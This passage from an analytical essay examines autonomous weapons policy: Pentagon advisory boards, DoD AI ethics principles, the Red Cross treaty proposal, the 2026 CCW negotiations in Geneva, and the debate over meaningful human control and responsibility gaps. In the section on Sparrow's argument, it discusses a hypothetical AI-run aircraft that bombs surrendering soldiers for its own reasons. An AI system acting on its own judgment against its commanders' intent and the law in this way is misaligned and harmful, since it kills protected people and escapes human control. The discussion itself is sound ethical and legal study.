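| Fitness | Best results in expected conditions against coping with surprises | Brittleness | Can it recognise a tank under snow or netting? |
| Plans | Following the plan efficiently against checking that it still fits | Persisting with the wrong plan | Can it detect that refugees have entered the square? |
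| Impact | Deciding in one place against spreading decisions out | High cost of coordination | Who keeps two munitions from hitting the same tank? |
| Perspectives | A close view against a wide one | Too much data, slow decisions | Does its camera take in the clinic as well as the tank? |
| Responsibility | Short-term against long-term goals | People and machines stop working together | Should it attack the first tank or wait for a better moment? |

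The framework is useful because it breaks up the question "how autonomous is this weapon?" into smaller ones that an engineer can answer. States that support "context-appropriate" control in Geneva would probably like it, since it is also based on the idea that the human role should vary with the task and the moment. But it sets no minimum level of human control, so a designer could assign target selection to the machine in every phase and still follow the method perfectly.

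### What stands in the way of trust

Four years later, the Defense Science Board defined autonomy again in its *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016), this time as the result of delegating a decision to an entity that may act within set boundaries. An autonomous system must be able to put together different courses of action and choose among them, while a system that follows fixed rules is merely automated. The Phalanx gun might not meet this definition, although the directive treats it as autonomous. The board's commercial examples included software that recommends cancer treatments.

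The study was mainly about trust. The board distinguished a machine's trustworthiness from the trust people place in it, because crews may rely on a machine that is about to fail or refuse to use one that works. The goal was for people's trust to match a machine's performance, and the board found several barriers to this.

Some obstacles to trust come from the machine itself. It may have different sensors from its human teammates and reason in unfamiliar ways, so that nobody can follow how it reaches a conclusion. It may be unable to detect that it is outside the conditions engineers designed it for, for instance when an enemy feeds it a false satellite position. If it learns from experience, its behaviour drifts from what the testers approved and the crew expects.

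Other problems arise between the machine and the crew. The board mentioned airliner accidents in the 1990s in which the pilots wanted to stay on the approach path while the flight computer had begun to climb for another landing attempt. Neither had a good way to detect what the other was doing. Clumsy screens and menus make this problem worse when time is short. The board also accepted that people do badly when automation runs into trouble and they must suddenly take over, and it wanted designers to look for alternatives.

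It asked that teammates be able to observe the machine's state, predict what it will do next, direct it (which includes stopping it), and audit its reasoning afterwards. The tank-hunting munition would have trouble meeting most of these requirements. If the enemy jams its radio, the officer can neither observe nor direct it. Auditing is also awkward because the munition destroys its recorder when it hits something, so it would have to transmit its data before impact.

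The board was fairly firm that people would define the limits of the machine's behaviour and the rules of engagement. The machine could keep learning within those limits during a mission, but only people could change the mission's parameters or the rules.

In the study, human supervision limits what the machine does but can also let it do more, whereas people debating autonomous weapons usually treat supervision as a limit. A person "in the loop" confirms the machine's actions and denies those that fall outside its design. A person "on the loop" can permit such actions so that the team can exploit an unexpected opportunity.

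### Testing software that keeps changing

Traditional testing checks requirements one by one and then certifies the finished product. The board judged this inadequate for software that learns. Such software can face more situations than anyone could test, and there may be no single correct answer to compare its choices with, since the software may find a better one.

The board's alternative starts with simulation. Engineers build a model of the system and its surroundings, run thousands of random but realistic cases, and measure how often the results meet the required standard. Testers then take the real system into the field and try cases at the edges of its range. If it behaves there as it did in the model, they can put more faith in the cases they only simulated. Israel Aerospace Industries used a simulator called Gazebo in this way.

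The board wanted developers to build, test, change and test again for as long as the system existed, and to keep the model up to date, which some Pentagon programmes had failed to do. It also wanted red teams, groups that look for weaknesses as an enemy would, to attack the design at every stage. An enemy might "mis-train" a learning system by showing it misleading situations. The board thought the Pentagon's habit of separating developers' tests from operational tests conflicted directly with this approach.

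Part of the testing could take place inside the machine. A second processor could run each command through a simulator before the machine carried it out, and reject any whose outcome would break a set of rules. The same processor could record inputs and decisions, like an aircraft's black box. The board also suggested that a learning machine come with a training history to help its crew.

The board proposed trying the new methods first in logistics, because anyone can measure whether supplies arrived on time and at what cost. This was a sensible place to begin, but the performance of weapons is harder to measure. A simulation can show how often the munition finds tanks, but it can show how often the munition mistakes a farm vehicle for a tank only if the model includes farm vehicles, in the right numbers and in realistic light. The board said that models must match reality closely, but could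 not say how anyone would know whether a model matched a town that no tester had visited. It did not propose an acceptable error rate, and the 2023 directive does not set one either.

### The minefield that picks its ships

Most of the 2016 study concerns uses that would trouble few people, such as clearing mines, moving supplies and detecting cyber attacks. In Recommendation 18, however, the board proposed that the Navy and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spend about $60 million over three years on an experimental "minefield of autonomous lethal UUVs" (unmanned underwater vehicles).

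An uncrewed submarine, perhaps close to 100 feet long, would set off from a distant shore or ship and find its own way to a harbour or strait. There it would release several small robotic torpedoes. Each would listen for ships, compare their engine noise and radio emissions with a database of signatures, and move to intercept any that matched. If one torpedo exploded or failed, the others would ideally spread out to close the gap, although the board expected this to be hard. The large submarine could relay messages for "limited minefield control". To keep the operation secret, the Navy might hide the activation order in noises resembling local shipping or sea animals.

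In the first phase of the experiment, surface boats would show that they could detect warships and home in on them together. In the second, engineers would repeat this with torpedoes under water, where communication is much harder. In the third and final phase, the large submarine would deliver the whole field. All explosive charges would be dummies.

Popular Science's *Pentagon Study Scrutinizes The Future Of Autonomous Robot War* connects this with a scenario at the front of the study, in which smart mines blockade the sea while "differentiating between fishing vessels and fighting ships". The recommendation contains much less about telling the two apart. It compares warheads of 200 and 1,350 pounds and raises the concern that existing vehicles are too slow to catch a ship, but it sets no limit on how often the torpedoes may attack the wrong vessel.

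There is a reasonable case for the idea, since a traditional sea mine also explodes without anyone's approval and may recognise ships more crudely. A mine that checks signatures and waits for an order to go active could spare fishing boats that an older mine would sink. But a mine that can move threatens ships over a wider area, and commanders may use it where they would not have laid the older kind.

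Under the directive, such a field would be an offensive autonomous weapon and would need senior review before formal development, though the experiment alone would not. The board was stricter about another of its proposals, a squadron of 10 to 40 drones to support small ground units. The drones could do much of their work without communications but needed a link when lethal force was involved. The board does not explain in the study why it treated the torpedoes differently. Perhaps the members assumed that there are fewer civilians at sea, or that radio works poorly under water.

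Peter Singer, a strategist at the think tank New America who had briefed the study, made the first of these arguments to C4ISRNET, a defence news outlet. He expected autonomous weapons to be used first in missions where civilian casualties were less likely, such as hunting submarines, or against targets that were easy to identify from their emissions, such as air-defence radars. Telling an Islamic State pickup truck from a civilian's would be much harder, he said.

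### From public hearings to a binding rule

Defense Secretary Jim Mattis asked the Defense Innovation Board for ethical principles in 2018 after a revolt by technology workers, as Klare (2019) recounts. Google employees had objected to the company's work on Project Maven. Some workers in the industry did not trust the Pentagon, which needed the industry's help.

The Defense Innovation Board spent 15 months on its *AI Principles*. It held two public listening sessions at universities and three round tables with experts, including human rights lawyers, arms control activists and retired four-star generals. More than 100 people contributed, and the public sent almost 200 pages of comments. The board also tested its drafts in a classified session and a tabletop exercise. It published its five principles on 31 October 2019, and Esper's revised version followed in February 2020. The Pentagon's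 chief information officer, Dana Deasy, confirmed that the principles covered both combat and other uses, according to the U.S. Army's *DOD adopts 5 principles of artificial intelligence ethics*.

The five headings survived unchanged, but the text under them did not:

| Principle | The board's proposal, 2019 | The Pentagon's version, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | People exercise appropriate judgment and remain responsible for development, deployment, use and outcomes | Personnel exercise appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for development, deployment and use |
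| Equitable | Take steps to avoid unintended bias that would harm people | Take steps to minimise unintended bias |
| Traceable | Technical experts understand the technology, with methods and data they can audit | Relevant personnel understand it, with the same provision for audits |
| Reliable | A defined domain of use, with tests of safety, security and robustness | Defined uses, with tests of safety, security and effectiveness |
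| Governable | Systems can avoid unintended harm, and a person or an automatic mechanism can disengage them | Systems can avoid unintended consequences, and have the ability to disengage |

The Pentagon's version is firmer in some ways. The department wrote that it "will" do these things, where the board had written "should". The department also extended "traceable" from technical experts to relevant personnel, which could include the people who use a system as well as those who build it.

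Other edits loosened the text. The board had made people responsible for "outcomes", and the edits removed that word. The practical difference may be small, because an officer whose munition hits an ambulance is still responsible for having used it, and the law of war still applies to that decision. Still, a critic worried about blame would most have wanted to keep that word. The edits also replaced "robustness", which means working in unfamiliar or hostile conditions, with "effectiveness", which a weapon could show in familiar ones.

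A system could satisfy the last principle even if no person could switch it off. The Defense Innovation Board wrote of "human or automated disengagement", so a machine that shut itself down would have met its version. The adopted wording requires "the ability to disengage or deactivate" a misbehaving system but doesn't specify who or what must do it. A missile that nobody can call back could therefore comply if it detected its own faults and broke off its attack. A missile that merely stopped after 30 minutes probably could not, because a timer does not respond to misbehaviour.

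The 2012 directive dealt with autonomy in weapons but did not address AI as such, a gap the board had pointed out. The 2023 directive closed that gap by incorporating the principles, and its requirement that staff be able to audit and explain the technology closely followed the "traceable" principle. This is the clearest case of a board's advice becoming a rule on autonomous weapons.

However, the process did not define "appropriate" any more precisely. The board took the word from the 2012 directive, Esper kept it, and the 2023 version of the directive used it again.

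### Industry ties, a lean towards adoption, and no power to enforce

Several companies with people on the boards sell autonomous systems and gain if the Pentagon buys more of them. The 2016 study's members included employees of Boeing, Lockheed, L-3, Amazon, Google and IBM. About 15 others appear as private consultants, with no mention of their clients. Klare notes Schmidt's connection with Alphabet, Google's parent company.

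The usual reply is that few people outside industry and the laboratories that work with it have built such systems, and that conflict-of-interest law covers members of federal advisory committees. A better reply is that some of the advice went against contractors' interests. In 2012 the Defense Science Board advised the services to buy autonomy software separately from the vehicle and to own it, including the source code, so that any company could improve it. Firms that made their money from upgrading their own closed systems stood to lose a lot under that arrangement.

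The 2016 study's lean towards adoption is harder to explain away. Frank Kendall, the under secretary for acquisition, requested the study and also briefed its members. When it was finished, he wrote in a cover memo that the ability to exploit autonomy was "critical to our maintaining a decisive edge", Inside Defense reported. The listed briefers include officials, officers, engineers and think-tank analysts but no human rights organisation. The board expected "cultural objections" to autonomy and proposed that each programme have a communications plan and engage the public routinely. To its credit, it wanted those plans to be open about safety measures, but it treated the objections mainly as an obstacle to adoption.

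The Federation of American Scientists' *Autonomous Military Technology at a “Tipping Point”* complains more specifically that the board did not examine catastrophic failures in any depth. It also quotes the board's requirement that people or machines be able to tell whether a system is working within its competence and act if it is not. That is a good requirement for one faulty weapon, but it does not deal with many weapons failing together, or with two sides' machines setting each other off faster than anyone can step in.

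Few critics outside the Pentagon were as blunt as the boards in 2012 about brittle designs and skipped tests. The boards' advice still leaned towards adoption, largely because officials had asked them how to adopt autonomy. The Defense Innovation Board, which was asked about ethics and had a wider range of people to consult, proposed limits.

The advisory boards cannot enforce their recommendations. The Defense Innovation Board wrote that the department had "sole responsibility" for deciding what to do with its report. Brookings' *Assessing ethical AI principles in defense* predicted that the Pentagon would carry out a substantial number of the board's recommendations, and the principles it adopted show that it did. Defenders can fairly say that an unelected committee should not issue orders, but this leaves officials free to choose which advice to take and how to reword it, as Esper did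 with "outcomes".

### One board in place of two

On 29 January 2026 Hegseth approved merging the two boards into a Science, Technology and Innovation Board. The War Department (2026) presented this as the end of an "alphabet-soup era" of indecisive, overlapping groups that held up results for the troops. It promised that the new board would be built on "speed and clarity".

The boards' work did overlap, since both had advised on AI and how to test it. But one was good at engineering and tended to answer the question an official put to it, while the other had spent 15 months listening to people who disagreed with the Pentagon. A board that values speed will find the first kind of work easier to continue.

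Section 213 of the negotiated defence bill of December 2026 would write the new board into law. This would make it harder for a future secretary to abolish the board, though the secretary could still ignore its advice. Section 223 deals with the advisory role of JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists who have studied technical questions, many of them secret, for the government since about 1960.

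## The case for a treaty requiring human control over attacks

The Pentagon's boards wanted machines reliable enough to trust. Supporters of a treaty worry about a problem that better engineering would not fix. As the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) explains in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the people who use an autonomous weapon will probably not know who or what it will strike, or when and where. Even if the weapon never malfunctions, they face this uncertainty because it is designed to find the target itself.

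### Where "meaningful human control" came from

Article 36, a small British advocacy group named after the treaty provision on reviewing new weapons, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013, in a paper on British policy towards unmanned systems. The international lawyer Masoud Zamani finds in the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is "Meaningful Human Control" in LAWS Regulation?* (2025) that the paper used the phrase in two ways. It first asked the British government to commit to "meaningful human control over individual attacks", and a page later asked it not to develop systems "that could undertake attacks without meaningful human control".

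Zamani finds this confusing, with some reason. A rule about attacks governs how officers use a weapon, while a rule about what a weapon can do limits what engineers may build. An officer who used the tank-hunting munition with great care over an empty desert would comply with the first rule, but the munition would always break the second because it could still attack without such care over a town.

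The phrase "meaningful human control" caught on anyway, and by May 2014 diplomats were using it at UN talks in Geneva. Someone who had worked on the idea later explained that it meant "a set of processes and rules", not physical control over the weapon.

In 2016 Article 36 listed the elements of meaningful human control. The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent. Its users should have accurate information about the result they want, how the technology works, and the place where they will use it. People should exercise judgment and act in good time, with some chance to intervene. Somebody must also be accountable for the result.

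Accountability is the easiest of these for the officer with the tank-hunting munition to satisfy, because the officer gave the order to launch. Testing can provide some of the predictability. Accurate information is harder to get, because a picture of the square taken this morning shows little about where a family's tractor will be in twenty minutes. The officer can intervene only if the radio works.

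Governments later produced a longer list, which Zamani takes from the UN Secretary-General's 2024 report. Besides having adequate information, people should be able to exercise the judgment that the law requires, limit a weapon's tasks, targets, duration, area and scale, change its objectives, and switch it off. Zamani objects that the list mixes legal duties with technical features and ignores the differences between weapons. Some munitions can't be recalled after launch, but it is fairly easy to establish who is accountable because a person launched them. Accountability is harder to establish for software that plans whole operations in place of a human staff, and the list does not settle whether such software is forbidden or only needs an off switch. Zamani concludes that "meaningful human control" works better as a guide to reviews and safeguards before deployment than as a test for soldiers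 in battle. Directive 3000.09 already works largely in this way, although the Pentagon avoided the word "control" when writing it.

### The Red Cross proposal: two bans and a set of limits

Since 2021 the Red Cross has proposed more specific rules that would ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot adequately predict and those that target people. The rules would allow other autonomous weapons but limit the kinds of target and the length and area of the operation, and they would require human supervision.

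The ban on unpredictable weapons builds on existing law, which already forbids indiscriminate attacks. The ban on targeting people would be new for most weapons. The Red Cross defends it in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), saying it is hard to imagine a realistic battle in which an autonomous weapon that targets people would not risk breaking the law. Such a weapon would endanger civilians and soldiers who are wounded, sick or trying to surrender, all of whom the law protects. The Red Cross adds that police forces might adopt the weapons, although human rights law lets them use force only as a last resort, and that armed groups and criminals might get hold of them.

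The proposed text would cover any autonomous weapon that is triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person or whose stored target description represents people. The first criterion closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty that banned such mines.

For the weapons that remain, the most important limit is on targets. The Red Cross would allow only "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars. A tank remains a military vehicle, but many other objects are lawful targets only because of how somebody is using them. The Red Cross gives the example of a civilian bus that temporarily carries soldiers and then returns to carrying civilians. A machine that had learned to recognise the bus as a target could attack it after the civilians were back on board.

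The tank-hunting munition meets most of these requirements fairly well, since its target is military by nature and it has a time limit and a boundary. The Red Cross would still want to know whether civilians live in the square and whether the officer can step in. It says the target rule makes the risk "significantly lower", but some risk remains because a tank's crew, like a soldier on foot, can surrender, and the munition may not recognise a white flag.

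The proposal is therefore much narrower than a ban on killer robots, and it would not restrict Phalanx or the Navy's other missile defences. It conflicts most sharply with Pentagon policy over weapons that target people. Directive 3000.09 subjects these weapons to senior review but does not forbid them.

### The argument from dignity

Many treaty supporters believe that letting a machine choose whom to kill wrongs the person chosen, even if the attack complies with the law of war. Christof Heyns, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, made a version of this argument to the Human Rights Council in 2013.

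One argument for a treaty is that killing is so serious that whoever does it should understand what they are doing and be able to hold back. A machine that compares sensor readings with a stored profile cannot understand what a life is. If it selects someone, that person dies without anyone having considered whether that person in particular should die. This would be wrong even if the victim were a lawful target and the machine made no mistake. Unlike most other objections to autonomous weapons, this one therefore cannot be answered by lowering the error rate.

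Opponents answer that older weapons, such as artillery shells, cannot understand what a life is either, and a gunner who fires over a hill may never learn whom the shell killed. If the gunner does not violate the victims' dignity, it is unclear why an officer who launches an autonomous munition would, and if the gunner does, the objection is to killing at a distance, which armies have done for centuries. A soldier may also see little dignity in being killed by a frightened or vengeful human.

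Treaty supporters can reply that the gunner at least chose a place based on a belief about who was there. An officer using a weapon that searches for people chooses a description, and anyone who fits it may die. This difference is real, but it is small in some cases, such as a barrage fired at night into a large wood.

The argument from dignity is most persuasive against a weapon that selects individuals by how they look or move. It does not easily justify the Red Cross's distinction between people and objects. A tank may hold four people, and dignity alone cannot explain why a machine may kill all four but not a fifth standing beside it. The better explanation is that a tank is a much more reliable sign of a lawful target than a human shape.

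### Does the law already require a person?

The legal argument for human control starts from who has to obey the law. A group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (the "GGE on LAWS") has worked on the issue in Geneva since 2017. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in its December 2025 draft, records that states provisionally agreed that the law of war imposes duties on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". Those duties require judgment. An attacker has to decide whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive, or whether a man with his hands up is surrendering, and the facts can change within a minute. Treaty supporters conclude that a person who leaves these decisions to a machine has not carried out the duty, and that the law therefore already requires human control, even though no treaty uses those words.

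Austria, Pakistan and the Red Cross take this position, according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. The United States answers that judgment and control are useful ways to comply with the law but are not legal requirements.

The American answer is quite persuasive. The law requires people to comply, but it does not usually require them to decide in the last few seconds. A commander who approves a barrage weighs the harm from the whole barrage beforehand and is not expected to make a new decision for each shell. The officer could likewise weigh beforehand the harm from attacking anything the munition might find in its square.

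This works only if the officer can foresee what the munition might find. That is realistic for 30 minutes in an empty desert but not in a busy town, and after six hours it may not be realistic anywhere. So the legal argument supports limits on time, area and surroundings more strongly than it supports a rule that a person must approve every shot.

If existing law already requires human control, as supporters argue, it is less obvious why a new treaty is needed. Austria's diplomats reply that without one, each state will interpret the law in its own way. The Red Cross has another reason to want a treaty, since its proposed ban on using autonomous weapons to target people goes beyond what existing law clearly forbids.

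### What the Geneva draft asked for

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has separate protocols for particular weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members held informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons in 2014, 2015 and 2016 before setting up the formal group, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2023 they gave the group three years to formulate "elements of an instrument", leaving open whether it would be binding. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept a "rolling text" that delegations revised at each session.

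His compromise on the human role was the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Bruun and colleagues report that most states liked including both "judgement" and "control", and most agreed that the necessary level of control depends on where and how an army uses a weapon. India and Israel had reservations, partly because they were unsure whether the phrase applied to the design of weapons as well as their use.

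| | Treaty supporters | Draft of December 2025 | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The human role | Meaningful human control | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Good faith human judgement and care" | Human control, in forms each state chooses |
| Its legal status | Many think existing law implies it | "Needed" to ensure compliance with the law | Useful guidance, not an existing duty | Existing law is enough |
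| The next step | Negotiate a binding protocol | Left open | More expert work over several years | More discussion in the expert group |

Under the draft, states should keep these weapons under a responsible chain of command and have a person assess the legal obligations. They should limit the types of target and the duration, area and number of attacks. The system should not be able to significantly change its own mission, for instance by learning during the operation, without human intervention. It should stay within a defined perimeter and attack only military objects.

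Under the draft, states should also ensure that someone can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it can destroy or disable itself. Because of the "and/or", the tank-hunting munition could meet this requirement by destroying itself after 30 minutes without finding a tank, even though nobody can recall it. "Control" in this sense is close to the duty in Directive 3000.09 to keep a weapon within its intended time and area.

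The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after further changes. The Red Cross had already complained that the summer draft no longer limited targets to military objectives by nature and did not ban targeting people. It still thought the draft was strong enough to begin negotiations. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text.

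Diplomats discussed the result a week later at a preparatory meeting, recorded in the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. Panama said the result lacked practical guidance on how to apply human judgment and control. France said the subjects still to be settled included limits on a system's ability to change its own mission.

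The word order had also changed. In August the Red Cross was still writing of "human judgement and control", but in September both Turkey and the United States referred to "control and human judgment", in which "human" applies only to judgment. That wording could help a government that wants to count a timer or an automatic cut-off as control.

According to the United Nations transcript of 4 September, In den Bosch said the group's description of an autonomous weapon depends on what a system can do, not on its purpose or main function. This is stricter than the Pentagon's definition. If the Altius drone could attack without an operator's approval, it might well fit the group's description, even though its maker's rule makes it semi-autonomous for the Pentagon. The group and the Pentagon treat target groups almost identically, so both definitions count the tank-hunting munition as an autonomous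 weapon.

### The objecting states' reasons

Russian diplomats are more comfortable than American ones with the word "control". At the September meeting, Russia called human control an important part of complying with the law, but wanted each state to decide the forms and methods of that control. It saw no convincing argument for imposing new restrictions in advance, and argued that autonomous weapons have large advantages and can reduce the harm war does.

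The United States praised the September report and asked for a mandate of several years, with more sessions and with subgroups on legal and technical questions. It hoped to work out how existing rules apply and when states should review a modified weapon, and it proposed that governments voluntarily share how they carry out their legal duties. The Trump administration is also wary of international regulation of military AI, and it voted against a related General Assembly resolution in 2025. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes the delegation as objecting that the text risked starting down an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance.

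India stressed that countries face "different security realities". It did not want rules that stigmatise a new technology or hinder legitimate research and peaceful uses, and it opposed a second set of rules made elsewhere. Turkey joined the consensus in September on the understanding that the text created no new obligations and did not require constant, direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. It has consistently opposed using the group's work as a step towards a binding treaty.

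These objections rest on a reasonable fear that careful states would obey a treaty and their enemies would not. The claim that existing law is sufficient is weaker, because governments cannot agree whether that law requires human control. An officer who asks what it requires will get different answers from the Austrian and American governments. More expert work might settle the question, as the American delegation hopes, but the experts had already met for thirty days over three years without settling it.

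### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The CCW's members hold a review conference every five years, and the seventh opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (Le Poidevin, 2026) had reported that diplomats expected difficult talks. Russia held up proceedings on the first day in a dispute over the rights of observers, according to *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (Arete News, 2026).

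Many states supported binding rules, but the number depends on what is counted. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) knew of more than 70 states, 66 of them CCW members, that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text. On 22 October, a group of 50 states led by Ireland asked for a strict negotiating mandate that included 25 days of talks in 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's reporting. Midway through the conference, the campaigners counted 98 states. Their headline was *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, while the legal news site Jurist wrote, a little more cautiously, that these states supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian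 Objections* (2026), also based on the Guardian's reporting, gives more than 100. On any of the later counts, most of the CCW's 128 members were at least willing to negotiate.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, follows the text through the week:

| When | What the text proposed |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
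| Thursday evening | The same, with every operative part in square brackets and "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
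| By 3:30 on Saturday | "Elaborate" in place of "negotiate", with no mention of prohibitions and restrictions |

Square brackets mark words that delegations have not agreed on. According to Løvold, American and Russian diplomats had both gradually weakened the text, but in the last hours Russia would not accept the word "negotiate". Its head of delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations.

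Under the final decision, the expert group will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" during 2027 and 2028. According to Jurist, the group will then recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. A later CCW meeting would have to adopt a protocol, again by consensus, so any government could block it at that stage.

The Swiss government and its ambassador Julien Thöni, who presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward". The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, called the outcome a "damp squib".

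Comparing the mandates gives the Swiss some support. In 2021 the CCW's members told the group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). The mandate for 2024 to 2026 was to "consider and formulate" a set of elements (United Nations, 2025). The group now has to produce an instrument, which is more than measures or elements. The word "elaborate" does not rule out a treaty either. In 2019 the General Assembly, on a Russian proposal, set up a committee to elaborate a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted it five years later. However, the group in Geneva does not know what kind of instrument it is writing, whereas that committee knew from the start that it was writing a convention.

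### Consensus, and the way around it

CCW members decide by consensus, so a text passes only if none of them objects. In theory, any of the 128 could have stopped the negotiations. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems* (Creutz, 2026) emphasises that the rule lets individual great powers block decisions, and they can usually withstand the diplomatic consequences more easily than a small country can. The CCW has produced no new restrictions on a weapon since the 1990s. Its one later protocol, from 2003, deals with unexploded munitions left behind after a war.

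Even some states that want a treaty defend the rule. South Africa asked for a negotiating mandate in September and, in the same speech, warned against moving the talks elsewhere. South Korea wanted all the major military powers in the process so that the result would be practical. A ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons would achieve much less if the countries best able to build them stayed out.

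The General Assembly in New York decides by vote, and no state has a veto. It passed resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023, 2024 and 2025. Bruun and colleagues report that the 2025 resolution passed by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. The United States, which had voted for the 2024 resolution, joined Russia, Israel, North Korea, Belarus and Burundi in voting against. China abstained. The resolution called for the Geneva group to complete its work "with a view to future negotiations", but many of the 164 states may have meant to support only that mild request, not a treaty.

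These resolutions are not binding, but the Assembly can start treaty negotiations or adopt a finished treaty for states to sign. It adopted the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013, after Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked consensus on the text at a UN conference. It can also consider police use and other uses outside war, which the CCW does not cover. The Assembly's 2024 resolution led to two days of consultations in New York in May 2025. Ninety-six states attended, and many welcomed the chance to discuss these subjects, though most still preferred Geneva as the main forum.

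Supporters could also negotiate a treaty outside the UN, as governments did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither treaty. Those treaties made the weapons harder to defend in public, and many members destroyed their stocks. But Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left the mine treaty because they feared Russia.

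A treaty made by either route would bind only the states that joined it. If the United States stayed out, an American officer could still launch the tank-hunting munition, or one that targets people, subject to US policy and existing law. Officers from an allied country that had joined might have to refuse to help with the weapon that targets people.

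## What makes control meaningful: the main accounts and the problem of responsibility

Both camps in Geneva assume that some person will answer for what an autonomous weapon does. Sparrow (2007) argued in *Killer Robots* that nobody could fairly be blamed for the actions of a sufficiently autonomous weapon. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Much of the later theory of meaningful human control is an attempt to establish what people would have to know and do to prevent such gaps.

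### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow imagines an uncrewed aircraft, run by advanced AI, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Nothing has malfunctioned and the orders were clear. The aircraft had reasons of its own, perhaps a calculation that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow's reasoning about who should face it here has four premises:

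1. An army fights justly only if somebody can fairly answer for the people it kills.
2. The designers cannot fairly answer for the bombing if they warned the army that the machine might attack the wrong targets, or if it has learned to act in ways they could neither predict nor control.
3. The commander cannot fairly answer for it, because the machine chose its own target and the commander's orders did not determine that choice.
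4. The machine cannot answer for it, because only something that can suffer is a fit subject for punishment.

It follows that sending such machines to war would be wrong.

Sparrow defends the first premise as a matter of respect. He argues that the least an army owes its enemies is that someone accepts responsibility for killing them, and that their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. He accepts that nobody is to blame for some accidents in war. A weapon breaks the rule only if it is typically impossible to find someone responsible for the deaths it causes, and he thinks anti-personnel mines already break it.

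The premise about the commander is the most disputed. An officer who fires artillery accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place, and is responsible if it does. Sparrow agrees that the same would be true of an autonomous weapon if its autonomy were merely unpredictability. But armies want these weapons because they are expected to choose targets well, and Sparrow thinks the officer is not responsible for a death that results from the machine's own choice. He compares the weapons to child soldiers. A child sent to kill a particular enemy may be more reliable than a bomb dropped from a great height, but the adult does not control what the child decides, and the child is too young to bear full responsibility. Sparrow expects that, for the foreseeable future, intelligent weapons will also make decisions that their users do not control, without being able to bear full responsibility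 for them.

Sparrow's argument is about future machines with something like beliefs and aims. He says that existing autonomous weapons are still like other long-range weapons that may go astray. One of his examples was LOCAAS, a munition that the US Air Force was developing to search 33 square miles, slightly less than the officer's 10 km square, for vehicles and missile launchers. The officer's tank-hunting munition has no beliefs or aims, so by Sparrow's standard the officer who launches it is responsible for what it hits.

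### Can the commander or the manufacturer fill the gap?

One reply to Sparrow is that a machine cannot relieve anyone of blame if it cannot deserve blame itself. Schieman treats an autonomous weapon as a tool, which may cause terrible things but is never at fault. Wood (2024) similarly argues that someone will almost always be plainly responsible for the decision to deploy the weapon and for what follows from it. Sparrow's argument requires a machine with enough agency to excuse its commander but too little to be guilty, and such a machine may be impossible.

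Child soldiers are Sparrow's best evidence that something can act outside its commander's control without being responsible for what it does, but the law on child soldiers also suggests whom to hold responsible. Using children under 15 in combat is a crime under international law, and in 2012 the International Criminal Court convicted the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga of recruiting and using them, not of each killing they committed. A court could likewise blame an officer for launching a machine that nobody could control. This is a lesser charge than murder, but it may be the accurate one, and it would give the victims' relatives somebody to hold responsible.

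A more careful version of the reply is that the officer controls a risk. The officer cannot determine which tank the munition hits, but does decide whether a munition searches the square, and so whether people there face the risk it creates. People are often responsible for risks they impose. This control requires the officer to have good grounds for believing that the real square resembles the one the planners had in mind. Those grounds are much weaker in a town where people and vehicles keep moving than in an empty desert.

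Legal responsibility is harder to establish. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders are criminally liable if they knew or should have known that their subordinates were committing crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. A machine has no criminal intent, so it commits no crime for which its commander could be liable under this doctrine. *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* (Danaher 2017) discusses the lawyer Neha Jain's survey of doctrines that might work better. Prosecutors could also charge the officer directly, but war crimes generally require intent or knowledge. An officer who took care and still hit a clinic would probably have committed no crime.

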